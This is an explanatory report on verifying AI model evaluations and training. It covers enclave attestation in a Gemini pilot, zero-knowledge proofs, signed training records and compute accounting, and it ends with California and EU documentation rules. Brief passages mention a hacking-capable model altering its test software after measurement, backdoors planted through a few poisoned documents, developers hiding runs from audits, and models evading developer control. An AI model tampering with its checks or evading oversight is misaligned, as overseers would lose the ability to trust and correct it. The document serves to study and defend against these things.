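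3. The chip signs a report that contains these hashes, known as measurements. The report also includes a public key that the enclave has just created. The institute uses this key to set up an encrypted connection that only this enclave can read.
4. The institute sends a fresh random number, called a nonce, which the report must include. Otherwise someone could load the agreed software on Monday, save the report, load altered software on Tuesday and send Monday's report again.
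5. The institute checks the signature and the random number and compares the measurements with the values it expects. It uploads its questions only if everything matches.

In a common design, the chip combines the hashes into one running value,

m_i = H(m_{i−1} ‖ H(layer i)),

where H is the hash function and ‖ means that one string follows the other. A change to any layer changes every later value, so an altered operating system can't hide behind an unaltered application.

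A measurement alone shows the institute that the enclave is running some fixed program, but not which one. People can read a program's source code, but the chip runs machine code built from that source, and two ordinary builds of the same source often differ slightly, for example because each includes the time it was built. A reproducible build produces exactly the same file every time, so the institute can read the source, build the program itself and calculate the measurement the enclave should report. It can also rely on other people's rebuilds, since one honest rebuilder who gets a different hash is enough to expose a substitution.

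The lowest layers remain secret even in the ideal case. Intel and AMD don't publish the code built into their processors, so users have to trust the two companies with that code, as they already do with the signing key. Trask and colleagues point out that these layers are the same for every customer, which makes it hard for a cloud company to use them against one victim.

Measurement also happens only when the software loads. If the measured operating system allows remote logins, an administrator could change the program after the report is sent, so enclave builders have to remove such features.

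M's weights also arrive after the measurement, so to tie a result to them, the measured program has to hash them and add that hash to a signed report. *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (Jin, Duan and colleagues, 2026) does this for a program's input x and output r by including d = Hash(x, r) in the report. Anyone who later receives x and r can recompute d to check whether they are the originals.

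### The seven steps of a run

This would be enough if L and the institute could read all the code to be run. But the code that runs M may be a trade secret, and so may the institute's grading method. PySyft, the open-source software that managed the Gemini pilot, lets each party black out parts of its code if those parts call only functions from an approved list. The list could include a function that adds two arrays of numbers, because it can't send anything out of the machine, but not one that opens a network connection.

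Trask and colleagues set out the whole procedure in seven steps:

1. The developer assembles the weights and the code that runs them, the evaluator assembles the questions and the grading code, and the two agree to work together.
2. One of them rents the enclave. This party can switch the machine off, but has no other special powers.
3. Each party asks the enclave for its signed report and checks it.
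4. If the two sets of code have to fit closely together, each party can upload a mock version of its model or questions for the other to practise on. This step is optional.
5. Each party uploads its real files and code, with any secret parts of the code blacked out.
6. Each party reads the other's code, along with confirmation that the blacked-out parts use only approved functions, and then approves it.
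7. Once both have approved, the enclave runs the test and releases the result to one or both of them, as they chose when they submitted the code.

### What the pilot tested

The model was Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small, inexpensive model from 2025. It ran on a rented Google Cloud machine with an Intel processor and one Nvidia H100, a graphics chip with its own enclave features.

AVERI, a non-profit institute that works on AI auditing, tested the model first, using prompts from AILuminate, a safety benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons. MLCommons describes AILuminate as more than 24,000 prompts in twelve hazard categories, and has published a demonstration set of 1,200. AVERI's prompts came from a reserve that no model had ever processed. They covered weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, hate speech, self-harm and violent crime. Singapore's AI Safety Institute then ran a separate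 test with its own private prompts, designed to draw out content that would be harmful in Singapore's context.

OpenMined, the non-profit that develops PySyft, describes an earlier trial in *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*. Anthropic and the UK's AISI ran that trial in 2024 using GPT-2, an old public model, and five rows of a public biology dataset, so neither side had confidential material at risk. The 2026 pilot was the first in which both sides had confidential material at risk.

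Neither the paper nor the announcements from Google and OpenMined give any safety scores. Google's announcement refers readers to the paper for the findings, but the paper describes the run without giving a refusal rate or the number of prompts. Leaving out results is defensible in a trial of a method, but it means the pilot has so far added nothing to public knowledge of how safe Gemini is.

Some basic facts about the run are also unclear. The paper refers to version 1.0 of the benchmark in one place and version 1.4 in another. It gives no version number for the model, although Google has offered more than one version under the same name. In September 2025, Basu Mallick, Lall and colleagues (2025), in *Continuing to bring you our latest models*, announced an updated preview of 2.5 Flash-Lite that used half as many output tokens as the stable version. A model that writes much shorter answers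 could well score differently on a safety test.

### Where the testers had to trust Google

Trask and colleagues acknowledge three departures from the ideal design, all of which required the testers to trust Google more.

Some of the code that ran Gemini was proprietary. The check on blacked-out code works only if that code uses functions from open-source libraries, and rewriting Google's code to do so would have taken too much engineering. AVERI therefore could not inspect all of the code, and the approved list could not cover the rest. Google told AVERI this and AVERI accepted it, but code that AVERI couldn't read was still handling the prompts that AVERI wanted to keep from Google. The enclave's limits on outgoing messages may have kept the prompts inside, but the paper does not show how well those limits would have worked against hidden code.

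Outsiders also could not produce identical builds of the operating system, because each build takes private signing keys as an input. Google publishes the source code and the expected measurements, and outsiders have validated the build process. AVERI could establish that the enclave was running the version Google had published, but it could not calculate the expected measurement from the source.

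The third departure is that a Google service signed and verified the pilot's attestation report. An enclave is supposed to protect its users unless the cloud company and the chip manufacturer work together against them. Google also owned the model, ran the cloud and built the operating system, so a dishonest Google might have been able to deceive AVERI without help from Intel or Nvidia.

Nothing suggests that Google did so. But the paper's abstract claims "cryptographic guarantees" that the model's owner does not receive the prompts, and this pilot cannot support that claim. Neither announcement mentions the three weaknesses.

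The pilot was still an improvement on testing through an online service, where prompts reach the developer's computers and one careless engineer could add them to a training set. In the enclave, somebody would have had to build in a leak on purpose. This protection against accidents matters because accidental contamination is probably more common than cheating. It also lets an evaluator reuse the unseen prompts on the next model.

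Using another company's cloud would separate some of Google's roles, if Google were willing to put its weights there. Trask and colleagues intend to work on the code and the attestation. They report that the main obstacle is now the human effort needed for legal agreements and code review, not the cost of computing.

### What the run proves, and to whom

| Question | What AVERI had to go on | What the public has to go on |
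|---|---|---|
| Was the agreed software running on genuine hardware? | The attestation report, checked through Google's service | The participants' account |
| Did the prompts stay hidden from Google? | The attestation, and its own reading of part of the code | The participants' account |
| Which weights did the enclave load? | Google's label | Google's label |
| How did the model respond? | The full responses | Nothing |

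Google's secret was better protected than AVERI's because Google controlled most of the system that held it. The public is in a much weaker position than either party, because the paper does not reproduce the attestation report and all 30 of its authors work at the participating organisations, half of them at Google.

The third row of the table matters most for identifying the model. The paper mentions no hash of the weights. The attestation would have been just as valid if Google had uploaded the wrong version by mistake. Even a published hash would not have shown that customers receive the same weights. The paper also does not say whether the filters around Google's public service were active in the test.

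Another gap is that the attestation covers how the model produced its answers but not how AVERI scored them, because AVERI's staff judged the responses after decrypting them. According to MLCommons' *Robust Assessment Standard*, AILuminate normally uses a set of specialised models to decide which responses break its rules, so any score AVERI published might not be comparable with the benchmark's other results.

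Running a benchmark in an enclave also doesn't make its prompts a good test. MLCommons warns that a good result on its benchmark does not mean a model is safe, that experts wrote the prompts artificially, and that scores vary considerably with the choice of prompts. Secrecy makes the quality of the prompts harder to judge, because neither Google nor anyone else can object to an ambiguous prompt they have never seen. Jin and colleagues similarly say that an attestation that a safeguard ran should not be advertised as proof of safety.

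Trask and colleagues also speculate that enclaves could help test models that are very good at hacking. They suggest that if such a model altered its test software, the hash would no longer match and the machine would stop at once. This does not follow from the mechanism they describe, which measures software as it loads and so can miss later changes, as in their own example of an administrator who logs in and changes the code afterwards. To catch such changes, the enclave would have to keep measuring itself during the run.

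### Attestable Audits

*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) describes a University of Cambridge scheme that addresses the public's weak position and the identity of the deployed model. The enclave publishes its signed result in a public log. The signature covers hashes of the model, the grading code and the questions, so everyone can see which files produced the score, but not what they contain.

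The developer can then serve the model to customers from another enclave. This enclave looks up the published result, hashes the weights the developer has loaded, and aborts if the hash differs from the one in the log. Every answer comes with a signed statement linking the prompt and the answer to the model and its test result. A mix-up like the one with Llama 4 Maverick would then be obvious to customers. This only works if the developer runs its whole service in enclaves, which is a demanding requirement.

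Schnabl and colleagues also include an optional first step in which an enclave compresses the model and signs a statement linking the original's hash to the compressed copy's hash. This statement is a much stronger lineage record than a parent model's name on a Hugging Face page, and similar statements could cover training steps.

The researchers' prototype ran a compressed copy of Meta's 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 in Amazon's Nitro Enclaves, which have no graphics chip. They gave it 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks.

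| | Enclave, 4 processor cores | No enclave, 4 processor cores | Graphics chip, uncompressed model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost per 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $0.12 |
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 202 |
| MMLU score | 51.4% | 52.6% | 58.9% |

Schnabl and colleagues put the enclave's cost at 2.2 times that of ordinary processors and 21.7 times that of a graphics chip. The first ratio is right (5.80 / 2.61 ≈ 2.2), but the second compares ordinary processors without an enclave to a graphics chip (2.61 / 0.12 ≈ 21.7). The enclave cost about 48 times as much as the graphics chip (5.80 / 0.12).

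A small test in the enclave would be cheap but slow. A thousand answers of 300 tokens each would cost about $17, compared with 36 cents on the graphics chip, and take about 45 hours instead of 25 minutes. An agent test that used 10 million tokens would take nine weeks in the enclave.

Most of this overhead comes from the lack of a graphics chip. Schnabl and colleagues expect that an enclave with one could reduce it to about five times. Trask and colleagues cite a 2023 Nvidia article for an overhead of less than 5% on the type of machine used in the Gemini pilot, but they did not measure it in the pilot.

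The compressed copy scored 7.5 points lower on MMLU than the original. The signed statement proves that the copy came from the original, but someone still has to decide whether test results from the copy represent the original well enough.

Users of the prototype have to trust Amazon, which makes the hardware and runs the cloud. Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the same audit on several manufacturers' enclaves, so that readers can rely on whichever they trust. This makes the result more credible but also makes a leak more likely, because breaking any one enclave is enough to expose the model and the questions. Researchers have found several ways to attack enclaves.

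### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof can remove the need to trust a chip manufacturer. It lets a developer prove that it carried out a calculation correctly without revealing the secret numbers in it. South, Camuto and colleagues applied this to test scores in *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (2024). The developer publishes a hash of the model's weights and, with each answer, a proof that a model whose weights have that hash produced that answer. Anyone can check the proofs and add up the score.

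Producing the proofs used to be far too slow for language models. South and colleagues needed 2,781 seconds (about 46 minutes) to produce one proof for a model with only 250,000 parameters, and each generated token requires its own proof. Checking a proof took less than three seconds.

Progress since then has been very fast. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) lists a system that takes about 13 minutes to prove that a 13-billion-parameter model has processed a text of 2,048 tokens, and a vendor's system that proves the output of a 31-billion-parameter model at 53 tokens per second on one H100. At that speed, the test with a thousand answers would take about an hour and a half. Xia and colleagues caution that the figures in their list are not directly comparable, and most of the other systems are much slower.

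These proofs do not solve AVERI's problem, because the developer has to run the model on the questions to produce the proof and therefore sees them. South and colleagues discuss hiding the questions from the public, and note that a score on unknown questions is "information-free in a vacuum". Hiding them from the developer would require an additional measure. The proof software could run inside an enclave, for example, but the evaluator would then be trusting the hardware again to keep the questions secret.

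| | Gemini pilot | Attestable Audits | Zero-knowledge proofs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can the developer see the questions? | Not if the enclave and Google's hidden code behave as intended | Not if the enclave is secure | Yes |
| Whom must a reader trust about the result? | Google, Intel, Nvidia and AVERI's graders | Amazon | No company, if the cryptography and the proof software are sound |
| Is there a check on the model that customers get? | No | Yes, if the developer serves it from an enclave | Yes, for each answer the developer proves |

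Proving that every answer came from the promised model would take a lot of computation, so South and colleagues propose that users challenge a few answers at random. If a developer secretly used another model for 5% of requests, 50 random challenges would have about a 92% chance of catching it (1 − 0.95⁵⁰).

Other methods are in development. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), which summarizes a May meeting of over 100 researchers and engineers, lists recomputation, physical sensors and formal verification as ways for outsiders to check AI systems without full access. Recomputation, which means rerunning a sample of the work on a second machine, is simpler than a zero-knowledge proof, but the second machine needs a copy of the weights.

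### Audrey Tang's proposal

Audrey Tang, formerly Taiwan's digital minister, proposes combining several of these techniques in ordinary model releases. In *Safety Cases We Can Check Together*, Tang (2026) argues that nobody outside a lab can confirm that the system in a safety document is the one they are using, or that a published transcript is complete. The name "Model 4.5" may refer to a different model tomorrow than it does today. UK AISI describes a safety case as a precise claim about safety, evidence, and an argument that links them. Tang's proposal has three steps, which mainly concern the evidence.

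First, the developer would include a hash in the name of every version it deploys, and would run the model so that the same input always gives the same output. The hash alone would be inexpensive and immediately useful, because it would prevent many honest mistakes, such as attaching one version's score to another, and customers would notice when a developer announced a new one. It would not stop a dishonest developer from displaying one hash and running different weights. It would also have to cover the filters and hidden instructions around the model, or two systems that behave very differently could share a hash. Identical outputs are harder to guarantee, because large services process many requests together and small rounding differences can change an answer.

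The second step is to run the tests for the system card inside an enclave that records the complete transcripts, hashes of the inputs and an attestation. This would have helped with the disputes over Anthropic's transcripts, since outsiders could have verified that nobody had edited them later. But an enclave can only show that the record of one run is complete. A developer could run the same test twenty times, get a valid attestation each time, and publish only the best result. To prevent this, the developer would have to register every run with somebody outside the company before it started.

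Many of the tests reported in a modern system card also couldn't run inside the enclave. The Gemini pilot used one graphics chip, and Trask and colleagues have yet to extend their method to the clusters that the largest models need. Tests with human volunteers, or with agents that work on live websites, depend on events that no enclave can measure. The question-and-answer tests that developers cite in decisions about safeguards would be a sensible place to start.

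In the third step, the developer would place an exact copy of the deployed system in escrow with a third party, who would hold it until conditions agreed in advance were met. For example, Tang suggests releasing it once public models surpass it on all tracked risks. Outsiders could then download the weights, confirm the hash and rerun the tests. Before the release, zero-knowledge proofs could show that the hidden model had produced particular answers.

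Escrow is the most ambitious part of the proposal and the hardest to carry out. It would give outsiders access they now have only to open models, and developers who expected such a check would have good reason to report their tests accurately from the start. But the check might come years after people had relied on the system card. The stored weights would attract thieves, and developers may not want to give away a model that still earns money or reveals how they build its successors. Someone would also have to decide that public models had overtaken it on every tracked risk, using benchmarks with the usual weaknesses. If that judgement were wrong, or if the model had a dangerous ability that nobody was tracking, nobody could take the weights back.

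## Records of training and computation: from MindEye 2 to declared compute totals

An attested test like Google's Gemini pilot covers one run of a finished model. It does not show how the developer made the weights, and large developers disclose little about that. Several groups have built tools that sign a record of each stage in a model's production, from the training data to the answers it gives users.

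### The MindEye 2 demonstration

MindEye 2 reconstructs the picture a person is looking at from an fMRI scan of their brain. According to *MindEye2* (2024), pooling several people's scans lets the model work with only an hour of data from a new person. The start-up EQTY Lab used this model to demonstrate its product Verifiable Compute, which Morrison presented in a short talk, *Verifiable Compute & Building Trust in Agentic Supply Chains* (2025). Morrison had just joined the company after 17 years in the US government, where companies still submitted test reports as PDFs, some made from screenshots.

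The tool runs the work inside enclaves on Intel and Nvidia chips. It records which data and code each computation used, where the computation ran and who ran it. A file called a manifest collects these records for training, tuning, benchmarks and inference (the model's use on new inputs). According to EQTY Lab's *AI Lineage Explorer*, which introduced an early version of the viewer, the software signs each statement separately and joins the statements in a graph, so different organisations can sign different stages. The network company Hedera says that a public ledger timestamps the manifest, which makes it hard to replace the file later unnoticed.

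Matching hashes connect the stages. The tuning record should give the same hash for its starting weights as the training record gives for the finished weights. Balan, Learney and Wood (2025), in *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines*, make this the central requirement of any such system but knew of no complete pipeline that met it with cryptographic proofs.

Anyone with the MindEye 2 manifest can check the signatures and whether the hashes match from stage to stage, without needing the scans or the weights. In the talk, the viewer also showed that the computations had run in North Carolina and which benchmarks had succeeded. Morrison described the benchmarks as verified without anyone having to repeat the pipeline. That is fair if "verified" means that the recorded code produced the recorded score. Verification in this sense doesn't establish whether the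 scans were accurately labelled.

Morrison put the cost at "only 10%" of the computing cost but did not explain how EQTY Lab had measured it. In its launch announcement, EQTY Lab (2024) also promises "certificates of authenticity and compliance", which the software issues to systems that pass its built-in checks. No authorised body decides whether to issue them, so they are signed records rather than certification in the usual sense.

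### What PAL\*M signs, and what it costs

A research system called PAL\*M has published measurements and exact definitions. Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues (2026), in *PAL\*M*, specify what an enclave hashes at each stage:

| Stage | Inputs | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Data preparation | Original dataset | Processed dataset |
| Training | Processed dataset, model design, training settings, tokenizer | Trained weights |
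| Fine-tuning or compression | Existing weights, tokenizer, settings, type of change, any extra data | New weights |
| Benchmark | Weights, tokenizer, test questions | Score |
| Inference | Weights, tokenizer, prompt | Answer |

A fine-tuning record containing the hash of the starting weights would have made it harder for Cursor to leave Kimi K2.5 out of its account of Composer 2, because anyone could have compared that hash with the hash of Moonshot's public files. Cursor could have changed the hash by altering the files slightly before fine-tuning, but then the chain of records would have begun with weights of unexplained origin.

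Large datasets are awkward to hash because they don't fit in the enclave's protected memory. They stay on an ordinary disk, where the machine's operator could change a record after the enclave has hashed the file and before training reads it. PAL\*M therefore hashes each record at the moment of use. Training programs read records in random order, so it combines the hashes by multiplication, which gives the same result in any order:

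H = ∏ h(dᵢ ‖ i),

where dᵢ is the record at position i and the multiplication is modulo a large prime. Including the position i exposes an operator who swaps two records.

Chantasantitam and colleagues report an overhead of less than 11% for common operations. Their own tables contain two slightly higher figures, and they calculate overhead as a share of the total time with PAL\*M. Most readers would expect the increase over the time without it:

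| Operation | Time without PAL\*M | Time with PAL\*M | Share of total time | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training GPT-2 | 401 min | 425 min | 5.6% | 5.9% |
| Fine-tuning Gemma-3-4B | 362 min | 370 min | 2.1% | 2.1% |
| Running MMLU on Llama-3.1-8B | 7.80 min | 8.78 min | 11.2% | 12.6% |
| 50-prompt chat with Llama-3.1-8B | 227 s | 256 s | 11.4% | 12.8% |
| Preparing a small dataset | 236 s | 379 s | 37.6% | 60% |
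| One prompt to Llama-3.1-8B | 14.5 s | 43.3 s | 66.4% | 198% |

The rows for training, fine-tuning, MMLU and data preparation are for data on disk. With the data in protected memory, training overhead falls to 0.014%. The overhead for the single prompt is so high because hashing the model's 15 gigabytes takes about 27 seconds, however short the answer is. A longer session spreads that time over many prompts.

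None of these figures includes the overhead of the enclave, because the comparison runs used one too. EQTY Lab's 10% may or may not include it, so the two systems' overheads aren't comparable. The experiments were also small by current standards. GPT-2 has 124 million parameters, everything ran on one graphics chip, and Chantasantitam and colleagues leave training across many machines to future work.

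### Atlas and its public log

*Atlas* (Spoczynski, Melara and Szyller, 2025) describes a system from Intel Labs that puts more emphasis on who can inspect the records. Software running beside each step hashes its inputs and outputs, and the enclave signs the result together with the hash of the previous step's record. The records go into a public log that accepts additions but no changes. Before the next step begins, a verification service checks the signatures, compares the files with their expected hashes, and traces the chain back as far as the user's policy requires.

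In tests that Spoczynski and colleagues call preliminary, which included fine-tuning the language model BERT, Atlas added less than 8% to training time. Chantasantitam and colleagues object that Atlas does not protect the graphics chip, and that it hashes whole files, so someone could alter a dataset after it is hashed but before it is used. Spoczynski and colleagues acknowledge the gap in support for graphics chips.

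They also criticise EQTY Lab's viewer because developers enter much of its information by hand and nothing guarantees that the files are authentic. EQTY Lab says that it signs every statement. Both can be true, because a signature on a typed statement identifies who made it without authenticating the file. The criticism may apply only to the early viewer, since Verifiable Compute uses enclaves, which can hash the file itself.

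### Steps that never enter the chain

Suppose L trains M in an enclave, fine-tunes it and runs benchmark B, all with valid signatures and matching hashes. An outsider can conclude that these steps happened in that order and that nobody altered the weights between them. If L had secretly trained M further before the benchmark, the hash of the tested weights would not match the hash recorded after fine-tuning.

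But L could have trained ten other models and signed only the records for the best one. It could have fine-tuned a copy of M on hazardous biology after the benchmark and given that copy to a single customer. B's questions could also have been in the original dataset, which would inflate the score even though the dataset's hash is accurate. The chain would remain intact in all three cases, because it doesn't require L to record everything it does.

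Spoczynski and colleagues write that their log helps to detect undeclared components and deliberate omissions. This is true when a missing component leaves a gap between recorded steps, but not when L did the work on other machines. Aguirre and Millet (2024), in *Verifiable Training of AI Models*, make a stronger claim for an earlier system that bound fine-tuning data to the resulting weights. They say a verifier could confirm that the fine-tuning introduced no backdoors (hidden behaviours set off by a secret trigger). Later in the article, they list detecting poisoned data and models among the problems the project had not addressed. The later statement is correct, because a poisoned dataset can be hashed like any other.

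Showing that a computation did not happen requires an account of all the hardware. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, say inspectors have to check the computation a developer declares and rule out large undeclared uses in both known and hidden data centres. For the known data centres, they propose compute accounting, which compares the declared work with the total the chips could have done. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) also describes this as the way to support claims that a computation did not happen. Compute accounting depends on knowing how much computation a declared training run needed.

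### Checking a declared total

Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in 2024, is a useful historical example because Meta published figures for two separate calculations. The usual estimate of training compute, which *UberWeb* (2026) applies to a range of open models, is

C = 6 × N × D,

where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. For each token, the model multiplies by each parameter and adds the result, which makes two operations. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more. Llama has 405 billion parameters and Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens, so

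6 × (405 × 10⁹) × (15.6 × 10¹²) ≈ 3.79 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

Meta's declared compute total is about 3.8 × 10²⁵. The match is weak evidence, because Meta probably used the same formula. Some sources, such as *AdditiveLLM* (2025), round the training data to 15 trillion tokens, which gives 3.65 × 10²⁵.

The second method starts from the hardware:

C = chip-hours × 3,600 × peak speed × utilisation.

Meta's model card, which Microsoft Azure's *Meta Llama 3.1 70B* reproduces, gives 30.84 million hours on H100 chips for the 405B model. NVIDIA lists the H100's peak speed as 989 trillion operations per second in BF16, a 16-bit number format. Utilisation is the share of that peak the chips achieve in practice, and Meta reported 38–43%. At 40%, the total is

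(30.84 × 10⁶) × 3,600 × (989 × 10¹²) × 0.40 ≈ 4.39 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

This is 16% higher than the first result. The first formula leaves out attention, the operation that relates each token to earlier ones, and this may explain more than half of the gap. OpenAI's GPT-3 paper, *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), left out attention because it typically used less than 10% of the compute. NVIDIA's figure for one 8,192-token sequence on Llama 405B is 2.17 × 10¹⁶ operations, about 9% more than the formula gives. Adding 9% raises the first result to 4.13 × 10²⁵.

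The remaining 6% could be time when the chips were reserved but not training. In a passage that Willison quotes, Meta's technical report mentions all the chips waiting while the system saved a copy of the weights, and the whole job starting up and shutting down. It also says that speed varied by 1–2% with the time of day, because the chips slowed down in the midday heat. The two totals agree if the average over all 30.84 million hours was 37.6% instead of 40%.

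The hardware method is easy to get wrong, and some plausible mistakes matter far more than attention:

| Mistake | Result for Llama 405B |
|---|---|
| Using the 39.3 million hours for all three Llama 3.1 models | 5.6 × 10²⁵ |
| Using the 56% utilisation of a much smaller training run | 6.1 × 10²⁵ |
| Using the H100's peak speed for 8-bit numbers | 8.8 × 10²⁵ |

The 56% utilisation comes from *Deep Ignorance* (2025), which measured 558 trillion operations per second on each of 128 chips. It also gives a figure of 70%, which compares the same speed with the highest anyone achieves in practice. A record of compute therefore has to state the number format and the speed that utilisation is measured against.

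The first method is harder to apply to newer designs such as mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token. Only those parameters count towards N. Moonshot's Kimi K2 has about a trillion parameters but uses about 32 billion for each token, so counting all of them would overstate its compute by a factor of about 31.

Distillation, in which a small model learns from a larger one's outputs, causes the opposite error. *UberWeb* puts Llama-3.2-1B at 5.4 × 10²² FLOP. According to *AdditiveLLM*, Meta also used outputs from the 8B and 70B models in that training. If both larger models processed all nine trillion tokens, at two operations per parameter per token, they would have used about 1.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, or 26 times the listed total. Whether a declaration should include that computation depends on its purpose, but the developer should state whether it is included.

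If the two methods agree, the developer's figures are consistent, but a developer could make false figures consistent too. Outside evidence, such as a data centre's electricity bills, is harder to fake. At 700 watts per chip, Llama's 30.84 million chip-hours would have used about 21.6 gigawatt-hours, which should show up in those bills. Baker and colleagues propose collecting such evidence with power meters and similar sensors.

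A developer could declare one model's compute correctly and still have trained a second, undeclared model on the same cluster. Meta used 16,384 chips, so 30.84 million chip-hours is about 78 days on all of them. Suppose an inspector learned that such a cluster had been busy for 100 days. At 40% utilisation, the other 22 days would be enough for about 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, nearly a third of the compute used to train Llama 405B.

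### Replaying parts of the training

Another way to check a declaration is to repeat some of the work. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, define a proof of training data as a procedure by which a developer can convince an outsider which data produced a set of weights. The developer hands over the data, the code and the checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved during training. Repeating everything would cost as much as the original run, so the verifier picks a few segments, retrains from one checkpoint to the next, and compares the result with the saved one. The error is

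‖Ŵᵢ − Wᵢ‖ / ½(‖Ŵᵢ − Wᵢ₋₁‖ + ‖Wᵢ − Wᵢ₋₁‖),

where Wᵢ₋₁ and Wᵢ are the saved checkpoints, Ŵᵢ is the retrained one, and ‖ ‖ measures distance. In words, it is the distance between the two end points divided by the average distance the weights moved. If the weights moved 10 units in each case and ended 0.2 units apart, the error is 2%.

A cheat who fakes only one segment in a thousand will usually escape a few spot checks. Choi and colleagues therefore added a test that takes little compute and runs on every segment. Models predict a text unusually well just after training on it, and this advantage then fades. For each segment, the verifier takes a sample of the claimed data and checks whether the model's predictions of it jump in accuracy at the matching checkpoint. If L trained on something else, they won't. The verifier also derives the order of the data from a hash of the dataset, so that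 L can't choose an order that steers the weights towards a model it has already made.

In experiments on GPT-2 and Pythia models, with up to a billion parameters in the published plots, these checks caught the known attacks using as little as 1.3% of the original compute. Choi and colleagues don't claim that the checks are provably robust. They also assume that the verifier is allowed to see the data and weights, and they expect the checks to miss a false report that gets only a few data points wrong. This is a serious limitation for risk assessment, because a small set of documents could be enough to plant a backdoor.

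Replays rarely match exactly, even when everyone is honest. A chip stores numbers with limited precision and rounds after each operation, so the order of additions can change the answer. Badash, Boneh and colleagues (2026), in *Hawkeye*, give an example in a 16-bit format whose largest value is 65,504:

(65,504 − 65,504) + 1 = 1, but 65,504 + (−65,504 + 1) = 0.

In the second case, the chip can't represent −65,503 and rounds it back to −65,504. Different Nvidia chips add in different orders. For one short multiplication whose true answer is 0.002, an A100 returns 0.0020 and an L40S returns 0. Over a long training run, these differences can accumulate and produce different weights.

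Engineers can control some causes of differences between training runs because they lie in the software. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) lists random seeds, data shuffling and algorithm choice, and cites a project that reproduced seven models exactly. With the right settings, training is repeatable on the same type of machine and software version, but generally not if the chip or version changes.

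*OVIG* (2026) describes a replay scheme in which verifiers tolerate small differences. Before the replay, the developer commits to checkpoints at regular intervals. These include the internal state of the training algorithm, so a second machine can resume from exactly the same point. Badash and colleagues object that a dishonest provider might hide a harmful change within the permitted margin. Their program imitates the rounding of three generations of Nvidia chips on an ordinary processor. It reproduced every matrix multiplication they tested, bit for bit, and the only information it requires about the original hardware is the type of chip. Because an ordinary processor is far slower, the method suits spot checks better than long segments.

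### Estimates for the largest models

According to *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (2026), neither replay with a statistical margin nor hardware attestation yet exists at the scale of the largest training runs. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* also lists replay methods among those that still need research.

*Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, 2026) is more optimistic. It estimates that a working demonstration is about 36 months away and would add 2–10% to the developer's costs for a model the size of Llama 405B, or $2–10 million on a $100 million run. In the proposed design, the developer publishes hashes of the model's structure, the dataset and the starting weights before training. During training, the chips publish hashes of intermediate results, and a device belonging to the auditor hashes the traffic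 between machines, which makes it harder to fabricate a run. The auditor then picks a step, and the developer reruns it to produce a zero-knowledge proof that the results match the hashes.

Most of the added cost comes from making the chips give identical results every time. This slowed training by 1.6–8.2% in tests of a 7-billion-parameter model on eight chips, and the estimate assumes that the same range holds for thousands of chips. One common way of splitting a model across chips currently loses 64–89% of its communication speed under these settings, and the researchers propose new software to fix this. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues contrast their figure with an earlier estimate that zero-knowledge methods would multiply the cost of training by about 500,000. The comparison somewhat favors their design, because the 2–10% figure excludes the cost of producing the proofs.

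The design also does not yet cover mixture-of-experts models, reinforcement learning, or training across several data centres. The researchers started with the simplest case and listed 13 open problems. Their estimate is a reason to fund the work, but an assessor in 2026 still has to trust the compute total that a developer declares.

### Compute totals and risk

A compute total is good evidence of whether a model exceeds a legal threshold, such as the EU's 10²⁵ FLOP, and of roughly how large the training run was compared with others. Llama 405B is well above 10²⁵ by either method. If the 6ND formula puts a model at 9.5 × 10²⁴, including attention could push it over the threshold, since another 9% would bring the total to about 1.04 × 10²⁵.

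A compute total is much weaker evidence about what a model can do. Baker and colleagues note that even reliable proof that a model used fewer than X operations would not show that the limit addressed the danger. *Deep Ignorance* compares similar models trained with and without documents about dangerous biology. The models used nearly the same compute but differed in their knowledge of the subject. An assessor can also learn almost nothing about safeguards from a compute total. The variants of GPT-6.2 Astra that SecureBio tested had very different refusal rates, although their training totals were presumably almost identical.

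## What California and the European Union require developers to document

A model's total training compute also helps decide which laws apply to it. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, covers general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The European Union's AI Act requires documentation for general-purpose models trained with far less compute. It presumes that models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations pose "systemic risk" and places extra duties on their developers. Llama 3.1 405B, trained with roughly 4 × 10²⁵ operations, is above the EU's systemic-risk threshold but below California's threshold.

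Under SB 53, the count includes the original training run, fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material changes. If a developer started from another company's model, the wording seems to include that company's training run too.

Anyone who has trained, or started to train, a model above the threshold is a "frontier developer". A "large" frontier developer also had, together with its affiliates, gross revenue of more than $500 million in the previous calendar year. Most of the duties that matter for risk assessment apply only to large developers.

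SB 53 does not require developers to publish their compute totals, so outsiders can't easily check which models it covers. California's Department of Technology must review the law's definitions by 1 January 2027 and consider whether outsiders can verify that a model is covered.

### California's transparency report

A frontier developer has to publish a transparency report on its website by the time it releases a new model or a substantially modified one. The basic report has seven items: the developer's website, a way to contact it, the release date, the languages the model supports, the types of output, the intended uses and any general restrictions on use. A large developer must add summaries of:

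- its assessments of catastrophic risk from the model;
- the results of those assessments;
- the extent to which outside evaluators were involved;
- any other steps it took to follow its own safety framework.

Catastrophic risk here means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The model must also have given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carried out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evaded the control of its developer or user. This definition does not cover the uneven error rates that Mitchell and colleagues designed the model card to expose.

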